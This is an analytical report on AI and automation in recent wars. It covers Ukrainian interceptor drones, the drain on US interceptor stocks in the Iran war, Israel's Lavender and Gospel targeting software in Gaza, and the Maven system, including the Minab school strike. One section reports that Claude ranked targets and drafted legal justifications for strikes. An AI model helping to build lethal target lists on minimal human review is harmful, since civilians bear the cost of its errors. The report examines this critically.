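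Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, by its security council's count, or nearly two for every drone and missile Russia launched that year. In April Fedorov said production was two to three times what the armed forces needed. If so, Ukraine is now shorter of people and radars to direct the interceptors than of the interceptors themselves.

### Automation on the defending side

Shooting down a Shahed with another drone takes several steps, and software can help with each. Radars and other sensors detect the raid, and a program merges their reports into one track per attacking drone. The next step, cueing, directs a particular crew to where its target will be. The crew launches an interceptor, a pilot flies it towards the meeting point, and terminal guidance can take over for the last stretch.

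Lyuba Shipovich, whose organisation Dignitas Ukraine trains soldiers in drone defence, told Asia Times that nobody can expect to have 700 operators for 700 drones. Speed also makes manual interception difficult. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h gains 2 km a minute on a Shahed flying at 180 km/h, so its pilot has time to correct mistakes. A jet Geran flying at 400 km/h would outrun the interceptor, which therefore has to meet it head-on. The two then close at nearly 200 metres a second, and a pilot who first sees the target at 500 metres has under three seconds to react. The video delay that Ukrainian pilots described to CSIS would take up most of that time.

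Russia has also made piloted interceptors easier to evade. Some of its drones fly unpredictable routes or carry rear-facing cameras, and one Russian system detects an interceptor's video signal and automatically jams its frequency. An interceptor that steers itself would not need that signal. The one-click interceptor of June 2026 is the most automated that Ukraine has made public. Euromaidan Press, citing Fedorov, reports that it is 95 per cent automated. That figure is not a success rate and is unrelated to Ukraine's goal of stopping 95 per cent of all incoming weapons.

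The reported success rates come from Ukrainian officials, at a time when Gulf governments are looking to acquire Ukrainian interceptors (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The security council gave a rate of 60 per cent, and Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, claimed over 70 per cent against Shaheds. Neither said whether the rate covers every launch or only the flights in which a pilot found a target.

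The claim about interceptor drones' share of kills holds up better. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) quotes an Air Force colonel saying that they make 30 per cent of all kills. A researcher quoted by the Ukrainian site dev.ua says that the figure is a share of all drones detected, including those that got through. The difference is small. If interceptor drones destroyed 1,500 of 5,000 drones detected, and the defence as a whole stopped 86 per cent, their share of the kills would be 35 per cent.

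Other figures have grown in the retelling:

- Fedorov said that interceptor drones' share of Shahed kills had doubled in four months. Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* made this a doubling of the whole interception rate, which is impossible, since the rate was already about 80 per cent in December.
- Fedorov also said that interceptor drones downed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March. Russia launched only 6,462 long-range drones that month, so at least four-fifths of the kills were other types, such as reconnaissance drones.

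These numbers are good evidence that interceptor drones work, but they don't separate AI-guided interceptors from those that pilots fly by hand, so they are almost no evidence of how much AI adds. Other cheap defences are on the way. Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Plans to Intercept 95% of Russian Air Threats* describes low-cost missiles entering tests, and Kryzhanivska reported in November that a Ukrainian laser had downed its first jet-powered Geran.

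Some defensive weapons have been able to fire by themselves for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun in service since 1980, can search for, track and shoot at an incoming missile automatically once its crew has switched it to that mode. It has this mode because a missile skimming the sea leaves only seconds to react. The Army's C-RAM gun is a land version. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences like these from its special review.

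These systems work best when every fast-approaching object is hostile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after classifying them as missiles, killing three airmen. Ukraine's airspace is far more crowded, with its own attack drones flying out while Russian drones fly in.

### The drain on interceptors in the Iran war

Iran responded to the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 with more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in four days, according to CSIS. After a week, its drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and its missile launches by 90 per cent.

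The United Arab Emirates published the most detailed tally. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that by 3 March it had detected 812 drones and intercepted 755, or 93 per cent. It had also intercepted 172 of 186 ballistic missiles, and only one of the other 14 came down on land. When the ceasefire began on 8 April, the totals had reached 2,256 drones and 537 ballistic missiles, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences engage 17 ballistic missiles, 35 UAVs* (2026).

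Iran had not run out of missiles by then. The Emirates faced about 46 ballistic missiles a day in the first four days, 9 a day for the rest of March and 13 a day in April. Janes (2026) also noted the increase in late March. The daily figures come from the Emirates, which had an interest in reassuring residents and investors, though a missile landing in Dubai or Abu Dhabi would be hard to hide.

Ballistic missiles caused most of the drain on Patriot interceptors, because only Patriot, the ship-launched Standard Missiles and THAAD (a longer-range American system that intercepts missiles at higher altitude) can stop them. Cheap Iranian drones are commonly blamed, but CSIS found that American forces rarely fired Patriots at drones, although Gulf states may have done so in the first days.

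CSIS estimates that the United States fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors in 39 days, out of a stock of 2,330. That is 27 to 37 a day, roughly 20 times the production rate. Ukraine had received just over 600 in more than four years of war.

After an interim ceasefire collapsed, the two sides exchanged fire again for about two weeks in July. Estimates of what was left then differ:

| Source | Patriot | THAAD |
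|---|---|---|
| CSIS, in Stars and Stripes (2026) | 759–827 left, about a third of the prewar stock | 234–278 left, of 452 |
| CNN, in Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) | half used | nearly 80% used |

The actual stocks are secret, and part of the gap between the Patriot estimates may come from what each source counts. CSIS leaves out up to 400 older PAC-2 missiles. Adding them to the prewar stock would lower the share used from about 66 to 56 per cent, close to CNN's figure. The gap for THAAD is too large to explain this way, since CSIS's numbers imply that 38 to 48 per cent of the interceptors had been used.

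Officials disagreed in public as well. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, dismissed the idea that interceptors were running low, according to *Mediators see progress in efforts to halt Iran war* (Magdy and Becatoros, 2026). Less than two weeks later, ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) quoted an official who said the opposite. Waltz was speaking during negotiations with Iran, when admitting a shortage would have weakened the American position.

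Israel does not publish its interceptor stocks, so it is harder to judge how far they have been depleted. American help during the Twelve-Day War with Iran in June 2025 gives some idea of the demand. US forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s, the Navy's interceptor for ballistic missiles. For the Emirates, firing two interceptors at each ballistic missile would take nearly 1,100, or 21 months of PAC-3 MSE production.

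### Defending against a great power

Magazine depth, the number of shots a defender can fire before it needs resupply, would matter in any war where the attacker can keep launching. It would matter more in a war with China, which according to CSIS has thousands of missiles in range of American and allied forces. If defenders fire two interceptors at each missile, 800 Patriots are enough for 400 missiles, and the United States could not put all 800 interceptors in one place.

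Cheap interceptors should also be useful against any opponent that sends slow drones, and the United States now builds such drones. But Ukraine's geography helps its crews. A Shahed needs more than two hours to cross 400 km of Ukrainian territory, and crews can wait all along its route. A ship or a small island has no territory in front of it, so its defenders would have one short chance to shoot down drones that all arrive together. Ukraine's crews also benefit because Russian aircraft rarely fly over the country to hunt them.

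Neither war tested a defence against everything a great power could use. An interceptor flies to a predicted meeting point, which is fairly easy to calculate for a simple ballistic missile. A hypersonic glide weapon manoeuvres on the way, and each turn moves that point. Russia has used fast manoeuvring missiles against Ukraine, but in small numbers. Iran had no stealth aircraft to bomb the radars and could not attack the satellites that warn of a launch.

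Radars are probably the weakest part of the American system. Manufacturers have delivered only 13 THAAD radars to the United States, and CSIS thinks Iran may have damaged or destroyed several. Small Wars Journal points out that the interceptors are useless without them. A great power could attack the radars from the first hour with far more accurate weapons than Iran's. A high interception rate against Iranian missiles is weak evidence of how a defence would perform after losing its radars.

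The Iran war also used up missiles that would be needed in a future war. CSIS expects stocks to take one to four years to return to prewar levels, depending on the missile, and judged even those levels too low for a war with China. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, describes the gap as a near- to medium-term risk in the western Pacific. The gap could still widen. In early December, talks between Washington and Tehran had stalled and Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen were attacking Riyadh, according to Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues (2026) in *Middle East War*.

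## Target recommendation software in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel used software at the start of the kill chain, to propose buildings and people to bomb. Terminal guidance and automated interceptors work later in the chain, once somebody has a target. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, gives the fullest account. Six Israeli intelligence officers said anonymously that in the first weeks of the war people approved the software's proposals with almost no checking. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny this. The officers and the IDF agree that people approved the targets, but disagree about how much those people had to examine first.

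### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) is software that proposes buildings as targets. In earlier conflicts, according to RUSI, the Israeli air force hit every target it knew of within a few weeks, so the military set up a directorate of several hundred soldiers and analysts to build up a stock of targets in advance. The directorate draws on drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and records of how people move. According to an IDF description (2024, updated October 2026), the Gospel merges such data and suggests which physical objects are more likely to have a military use. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023. The military said it had used AI to select many of them but did not say what share.

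Lavender proposes people as targets. Its developers give it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the program looks for the same characteristics in almost everyone else in Gaza, which has a population of 2.3 million. It scores each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it becomes a potential target. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of useful characteristics, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

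In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, who studied the system together, Rehak calls its method "positive-unlabeled learning". The program has confirmed examples of militants but none of civilians, so it can measure only how closely a person resembles the militants. A civil defence worker who makes many short calls during air raids may resemble them too. Rehak's description is a reconstruction based partly on press reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

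The third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. Officers told Abraham that a man was easier to find at home than anywhere else. The link between a person and a phone was unreliable, since Gazans often changed phones in wartime or gave them to relatives. The person could also leave before the bomb arrived, and in some strikes nobody had checked again and the target was not in the house. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that officers more recently described a cruder signal to the makers of the documentary *NAZA*. They said the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's hacked phone, could be enough to trigger a strike. The IDF's published description covers the Gospel and Lavender but not "Where's Daddy?".

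| Step | Officers' account, in Abraham | IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a person | Lavender's score is above the threshold | A trained analyst identifies the target and may not rely on the tool alone |
| Checking | About 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target is a man | The analyst examines the underlying sources, and an authorised intelligence officer approves |
| Expected civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 allowed for a junior operative, and over 100 for some commanders | Staff assess each strike individually |
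| Decision to strike | Officers had blanket approval to adopt the lists; one said he had authorised strikes on hundreds of homes | An operational commander decides |

### Where the figures come from

Four of Abraham's six sources gave the figure of 37,000 marked people. One of them, a senior officer called B., said this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold. One officer gave the figure of 20 seconds when describing his own routine. Two sources gave the limit of 15 or 20 civilians. Intelligence staff arrived at the 90 per cent accuracy figure about two weeks into the war by checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand. For all these figures, Abraham relies on the word of officers he does not name.

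For *NAZA* (+972 Magazine, 2026), whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They had already used some of this testimony in their articles, so the 24 are not a separate check on the original six. Better corroboration comes from *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It describes an order, issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike.

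The IDF responded to the film in detail on 1 October 2026. According to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, the IDF said it has never let AI select targets independently and that its directives never gave "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. It also denied ever planning a strike expected to kill 500 civilians, the film's figure, "or anything close to that number". According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the interviewees had seen only the early intelligence stages and gave no dates, places or casualty figures that anyone could check.

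The objection about early stages is partly convincing, because an analyst who marks a house may not know what a commander later weighed or whether a pilot called off the attack. It is much less convincing about the analysts' own work, such as how long they spent on a name and what they had to read, because they would know that better than anyone.

In the dispute over permitted deaths, the IDF's denial of automatic approval and Kingsley's account of the order can both be true. A limit of 20 does not oblige an officer to approve a strike that might kill 19 people. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* (2026) describes the military's formula as one that never leads to approval by itself. The limit's practical effect depended on how often officers refused strikes that fell under it, and neither side has published that.

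In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" and that it used no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This denial is hard to accept as it stands, because Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results, set a threshold, and had used the machine to find missile squad commanders in 2021. That machine may not have been Lavender, or the military may not count a ranking as a prediction, but an Israeli unit had built something very similar to what the officers described.

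### What 90 per cent accuracy means

If nine in ten of the 37,000 marked people were correctly identified, the list contained 3,700 wrong names. Because the sample had 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly lie between about 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, which gives 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names.

The threshold matters more, because the sample measured accuracy at one setting and the officers kept changing it. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked "at a lower threshold". People lower down the ranking look less like known militants, so a larger share of them will be misidentified. Suppose the threshold checked produced 20,000 names, 10 per cent of them wrong, and a lower one added 17,000 names, 30 per cent of them wrong. The full list would contain 7,100 errors, and its accuracy would have fallen from 90 to 81 per cent. Nobody has published the real numbers for each setting.

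Even a small error rate adds thousands of names, because nearly everyone the program scores is a civilian. Wrongly marking 3,700 of 2.3 million people is an error rate of 0.16 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, which is still low for a program that bases its predictions on phone records, it would wrongly mark about 11,500.

The accuracy figure also depends on what counted as correct. Abraham reports that the sample tested for "affiliation with Hamas", which governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A reviewer using the same loose definition would have marked a police officer as correct. The table shows how many of the 37,000 would not have been fighters if assumed shares of the 33,300 "correct" names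 belonged to such people.

| Share of "correct" names who were not fighters | Non-fighters on the list | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,700 | 10% |
| 15% | 8,700 | 24% |
| 30% | 13,700 | 37% |

In all three rows the measured accuracy is still 90 per cent. A looser definition can raise it by counting some of the program's mistakes as correct answers. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the figure until they know what the reviewers were told to look for. The law's definition is narrower, and the IDF's own rules limit human targets to members of an armed group's military wing and people who directly take part in fighting.

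None of these totals is the number of people killed by mistake, because Israel did not strike everyone on the list. An Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 militants as killed or probably killed by any means as of May 2025, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. That is about a quarter of 37,000.

### Twenty seconds and automation bias

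Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that watched the instruments and was usually right. Those with the computer were worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Training may not correct this quickly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those with the least experience tended slightly to distrust it.

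Officers in Gaza had some of the same attitude. B. said he trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine made it easier because it worked "coldly". But automation bias describes someone who is supposed to check and doesn't, and by the officers' account, their superiors had told them they didn't need to look at the raw intelligence. If so, most of the haste came from an instruction, and better training for the reviewers would have changed little. Automation bias may have mattered more among the commanders, who trusted the whole list on the basis of a single sample.

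A 20-second check that the target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake, for example because her husband had given her his phone. It would miss men wrongly identified as militants, such as a policeman, a militant's brother or a man with the same name and nickname as a militant. If a tenth of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women, the check would still leave 3,330.

Lack of time does not fully explain such short reviews. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, less than a month's work for one person. At an hour each, 200 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in under three weeks, and the targeting directorate had hundreds of staff. They had other work, and information about where a person is goes out of date quickly, but they could have properly checked each person's identity. Another officer told Abraham this didn't happen because nobody wanted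 to invest "manpower and time" in a junior militant.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the target recommendation model while it was in use. The IDF says it assesses its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents, but even 1,000 reviews would amount to less than 5 per cent of the targets it hit in the first ten weeks of the war. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that attacks based on a tool's recommendation without sufficient scrutiny violate the laws of war if they harm civilians.

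### Did the software or the policy cause the scale of killing?

Gaza's health authorities reported more than 73,000 Palestinians killed by September 2026, but the civilian share is disputed. In May 2025 the death toll was about 53,000. If the only fighters among them were the 8,900 militants in the Israeli database, 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The Forward called that inference highly questionable. The database holds people whom Israeli intelligence could name, so it must have missed some fighters who died in tunnels or whom nobody identified. But even if Israel had killed twice as many fighters as it listed, two-thirds of the dead would have been civilians. The official toll also leaves out many people still under the rubble, where rescuers were finding whole families as late as September 2026.

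A simple formula helps to separate the causes. If Israel strikes N homes, kills an average of b bystanders in each, and has the wrong man in a share e of them, then

civilians killed ≈ N × (b + e)

Suppose there are 1,000 strikes, three bystanders die in each, and one target in ten is wrong. The strikes kill 3,100 civilians, 100 of them wrongly targeted. With perfectly accurate software they would kill 3,000, or 3 per cent fewer. If officers had instead halved the number of bystanders killed, by refusing more strikes or using smaller bombs, the total would be 1,600. So Lavender's errors, which have received most of the attention, probably caused a small part of the civilian deaths, far fewer than the bystander deaths that people decided to permit.

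The choice of weapon was also a matter of policy. Officers said that the military preferred unguided bombs for junior targets, to save the expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs could bring down a whole building. The IDF told the Guardian that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that its pilots released the unguided ones accurately. But an accurate bomb that destroys a house still kills the family inside. *When Military Targeting of Hamas Combatants Was Misrepresented as Genocide* (2024) uses the Gaza health ministry's data to test whether the bombing was random. A finding that it was not random would not show that most of the dead were fighters, because a campaign can aim every bomb at a particular fighter and still kill mostly civilians if it strikes the fighters at home.

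The software mainly affected N, the number of strikes. In earlier wars, officers told Abraham, the military marked only senior commanders for attack at home, a few dozen people, and staff could build each case by hand. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so it had no list of them. B. described Lavender as the answer to that problem. The policy called for tens of thousands of targets, which analysts could not have identified by hand nearly as quickly.

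The timing suggests that policy was the first cause of the high death toll. The order that allowed up to 20 civilian deaths came on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Gaza's health ministry had counted roughly 4,400 dead by 21 October, so Israel was killing about 310 people a day before it relied on Lavender. By the truce of 24 November the toll was some 15,000, according to Abraham, so the daily rate over those five weeks was again about 310. If Lavender's lists had driven the killing, the rate should have risen. The comparison is rough, because Israeli ground forces entered Gaza in late October, counting became harder, and the military already had the Gospel.

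Without software, though, the pace might have fallen. The air force had run out of targets before, and B. said that officers in this war "finished" their targets very quickly while superiors shouted for more. When a list ran out, the officers lowered the threshold to get a new one. Being able to do this probably mattered more in the second month than in the first.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that Israeli leaders' intent was the main cause of Gaza's destruction and the software was the means. He adds that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. This is a good point about records, because a score, a named target and an officer's approval produce a file for each strike, and the file looks much the same whether the officer spent 20 seconds or two days on it. Ben Daniel writes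 for the magazine that broke the Lavender story and regards the war as a genocide, as do a UN commission and leading human rights groups. The IDF rejects that charge and says there was never any intent to destroy a group. The IDF (2025) defends its conduct in the first weeks by citing the urgent need to repel an invasion by thousands of militants.

Israeli officials also argue that the tools saved lives. The IDF told the Washington Post that they had "minimized collateral damage", according to The Jerusalem Post. The IDF has not published figures that would show this. Even if better information reduced the deaths per strike, total deaths could rise if the tools also led to more strikes. For example, if deaths per strike fell by a fifth but the number of strikes doubled, total deaths would rise by 60 per cent.

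On this evidence, policy explains most of the scale of the killing, and software made the policy much easier to carry out and sustain. Stricter rules would have saved many lives even if Lavender had kept running. Removing Lavender but keeping the rules would probably have slowed the bombing after some weeks, unless commanders had turned to other kinds of target. They did have other kinds. For example, one officer told Abraham that Israel also toppled evacuated high-rises purely as a deterrent.

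### A territory under constant watch

Lavender depended on data that an army can rarely obtain about an enemy. Rehak lists phone locations, camera footage, payments, drone images and family relationships, which Israel could collect because it had long controlled much of life in Gaza. An army fighting a great power would have no comparable data on enemy soldiers and little use for scoring them individually. It would be looking for ships, launchers and headquarters, so the Gospel is the closer parallel, but far less is known about how well it worked.

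Israel's aircraft also met almost no air defence. At five in the morning they could bomb the houses that officers had marked, and they could return the next night. Against working air defences, each strike would have risked a crew or used up a scarce long-range missile, so commanders would have had a strong reason to reject doubtful targets that they could bomb easily in Gaza. Hamas could not jam the sensors or their data links either. Its members could hide and swap phones, but it could not fill Israel's databases with false signals on the scale that a great power might. AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war at least involved a state opponent.

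Human approval should become a formality in other wars more easily than Gaza's other conditions would recur, since this did not depend on Gaza's surveillance or uncontested airspace. Software proposed more targets than people were willing to check, commanders accepted the error rate found in a sample, and superiors demanded more targets every day. A war between great powers could create the same pressure within hours, and haste would be easier to justify because the targets would be moving and shooting back. Reviewers who spend 20 seconds on each proposal would also have to spot enemy decoys, which the officers in Gaza seldom had to do.

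## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States opened its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 by hitting more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. American officers used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. About an hour after the bombing began, an American attack hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has demonstrated Maven in public but has published nothing from its inquiry into the school attack. Outsiders therefore know much more about how Maven is meant to work than about how officers used it that morning.

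### From data feed to strike order

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to develop software that could sort through drone video nobody had time to watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the present system in detail, based on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by Katrina Manson.

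When an analyst is looking for a mobile radar on the Iranian coast, for example, Maven first combines the data on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown a lot. Maven also checks new information against the military's own databases, such as those of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to Defense One (2026).

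Image-recognition software then searches the pictures and draws a yellow box around anything it identifies as a radar. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. CSIS says Maven has improved greatly since then but gives no newer accuracy figure.

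After the analyst selects the radar, Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft, ships or launchers that could hit it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the attack and watches the result in the same program. Damage reports feed into the next list of targets. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that staff used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

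Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) states that people selected all the targets in Iran. The head of Palantir's British business also said that a human always makes the ultimate decision, but called this "the current set-up", according to MyJoyOnline. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports that company representatives said in May that the software can connect the sensor to the weapon without further human involvement once an operator has approved the target. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

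Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software removed nine-tenths of the gathering, a 100-minute job would take 12.7 minutes, with three still spent on analysis. An office could therefore work about eight times faster without anyone spending longer thinking about a target.

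### What Claude did

Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Maven already used image recognition to find objects in pictures, and Claude lets it work with text and answer questions in ordinary English. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using the combined system to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an American article reposted by the Argentine defence university UNDEF, adds that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes.

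The Decoder, citing earlier reports, credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, the same number the military hit. Officers may have struck nearly everything it proposed, but it seems more likely that reporters merged the two figures as they repeated them. None of these accounts identifies a target that Claude found by itself, which is different from ranking a list that analysts have already compiled.

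When the war began, Anthropic and the Pentagon were openly disputing the terms for using Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic is challenging the label in court. Neither ban would have kept Claude out of Maven's target lists, because a list that people must approve is not an autonomous weapon. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

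### Did the software make a tenfold difference?

By 5 March the United States had hit more than 2,000 targets. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 325 a day after the first day. These are the military's own figures, and they depend on what it counts as one target. Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit the school in Minab and 12 other structures in the adjacent compound, which the military could count as one target or 13.

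CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not show how it calculated that ratio. In Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If planners managed even half as much in 2003 without Maven, software cannot have increased the number of targets an air force can hit in a day tenfold.

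Other large ratios describe office work:

| Source | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Targets hit in the first 24 hours, against what was possible before Maven | 10 |
| Cooper, in Bloomberg Government | Scale of the assault, against Iraq in 2003 | Nearly 2 |
| An anonymous intelligence official, in CSIS | Targeting speed with image recognition, and the further gain from language models | 10, then 5 |
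| An assessment of army exercises in 2023–2024, in CSIS | Staff needed to match a 2003 targeting cell | 100 |

In the exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff in Iraq in 2003. But the exercise team was not under fire, and the Iraq cell specialised in targets that had to be hit quickly, where faster paperwork helps most.

A large part of the first day's work needed no such speed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a target list that the military had compiled over decades and that people reviewed 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If L targets are ready beforehand, staff can process n new ones a day by hand, and software makes them m times faster, the first day's total rises by a factor of

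R = (L + m·n) / (L + n)

If 800 targets were already prepared and staff could have added 20 by hand, software that made them ten times faster would let them add 200. The total would rise from 820 to 1,000, an increase of 22 per cent. The full tenfold gain would show in the number of strikes only after the prepared list ran out. The later weeks are therefore a better test of Maven than the first day, but nobody has published how many of those 325 targets a day were new. The supply of aircraft and missiles also limits the number of strikes, however quickly software helps staff add targets.

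Maven probably saved a lot of staff time and made it easier to keep up a high pace for weeks. The evidence that it made the first day of strikes ten times bigger is poor.

### Fourteen minutes a target

The time available to review each target follows from three numbers. If R reviewers each work h hours a day and check N targets, each target gets

t = 60·R·h / N minutes

If 20 reviewers, the size of the cell in the exercises, each worked one 12-hour shift without a break and did nothing else, they would have 14,400 minutes in total, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets for Iran, so the table varies the assumptions.

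| Assumption | Targets | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers on the first day | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| The same, with two reviewers checking every target | 1,000 | 7 minutes |
| 20 reviewers on an average later day | 325 | 44 minutes |
| 20 reviewers with 30 days before the war | 1,000 | 7 hours |
| 2,000 reviewers on the first day | 1,000 | 24 hours |

Fourteen minutes is about 40 times as long as the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer described spending on a name from Lavender. It should be enough time to check on a recent satellite picture whether a building still looks like a barracks, but it is much too short to investigate a doubtful case, estimate who else might be nearby and take legal advice.

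The table also shows that the first day's rush cannot by itself explain a mistake about a building that had stood in the same place for years, because a fixed target can be checked before the war. Comparing old and new pictures of 1,000 sites at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or about one shift for 20 people. Analysts had other work, and reading such images takes skill, but the job was small enough that they could have done it if ordered to.

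### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once belonged to the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a wall separated the two by 2016, based on Amnesty's analysis of satellite images. The New York Times (2026) dated the fence between them to the same period. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website.

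American databases still listed the site as military. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The entry stayed unchanged for almost seven more years. The account of the note comes from Bloomberg's September investigation, based on officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it at length. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but the Los Angeles Times also reported the missed note, according to The Decoder.

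The school was on a US target list, according to a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The attack came at around 10:45 a.m., while pupils were in class. Bloomberg counted two Tomahawk cruise missile hits on the school and its grounds, whereas the reconstruction in Just Security lists three hits. The missiles probably worked as designed and hit the locations planners had given them, so better guidance would not have saved anyone.

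Estimates of the death toll differ. UN-appointed investigators counted 157 dead, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), which also gives the local prosecutor's figures. Iranian state media reported a much higher number, which Egypt Independent repeats.

| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| UN mission, in Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156 | 120 |
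| Amnesty International | 156 | More than 120 |
| Washington Post in March, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Iranian state media, in Egypt Independent | 182 | 168 |

The best estimate is about 157 deaths, because three of the counts agree to within one death, including one by an Iranian official whose government had no reason to understate the toll. The often-cited figure of "at least 168 killed" may come from the state media's count of children alone.

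### Why nobody caught the old entry

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed three things: old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI under time pressure.

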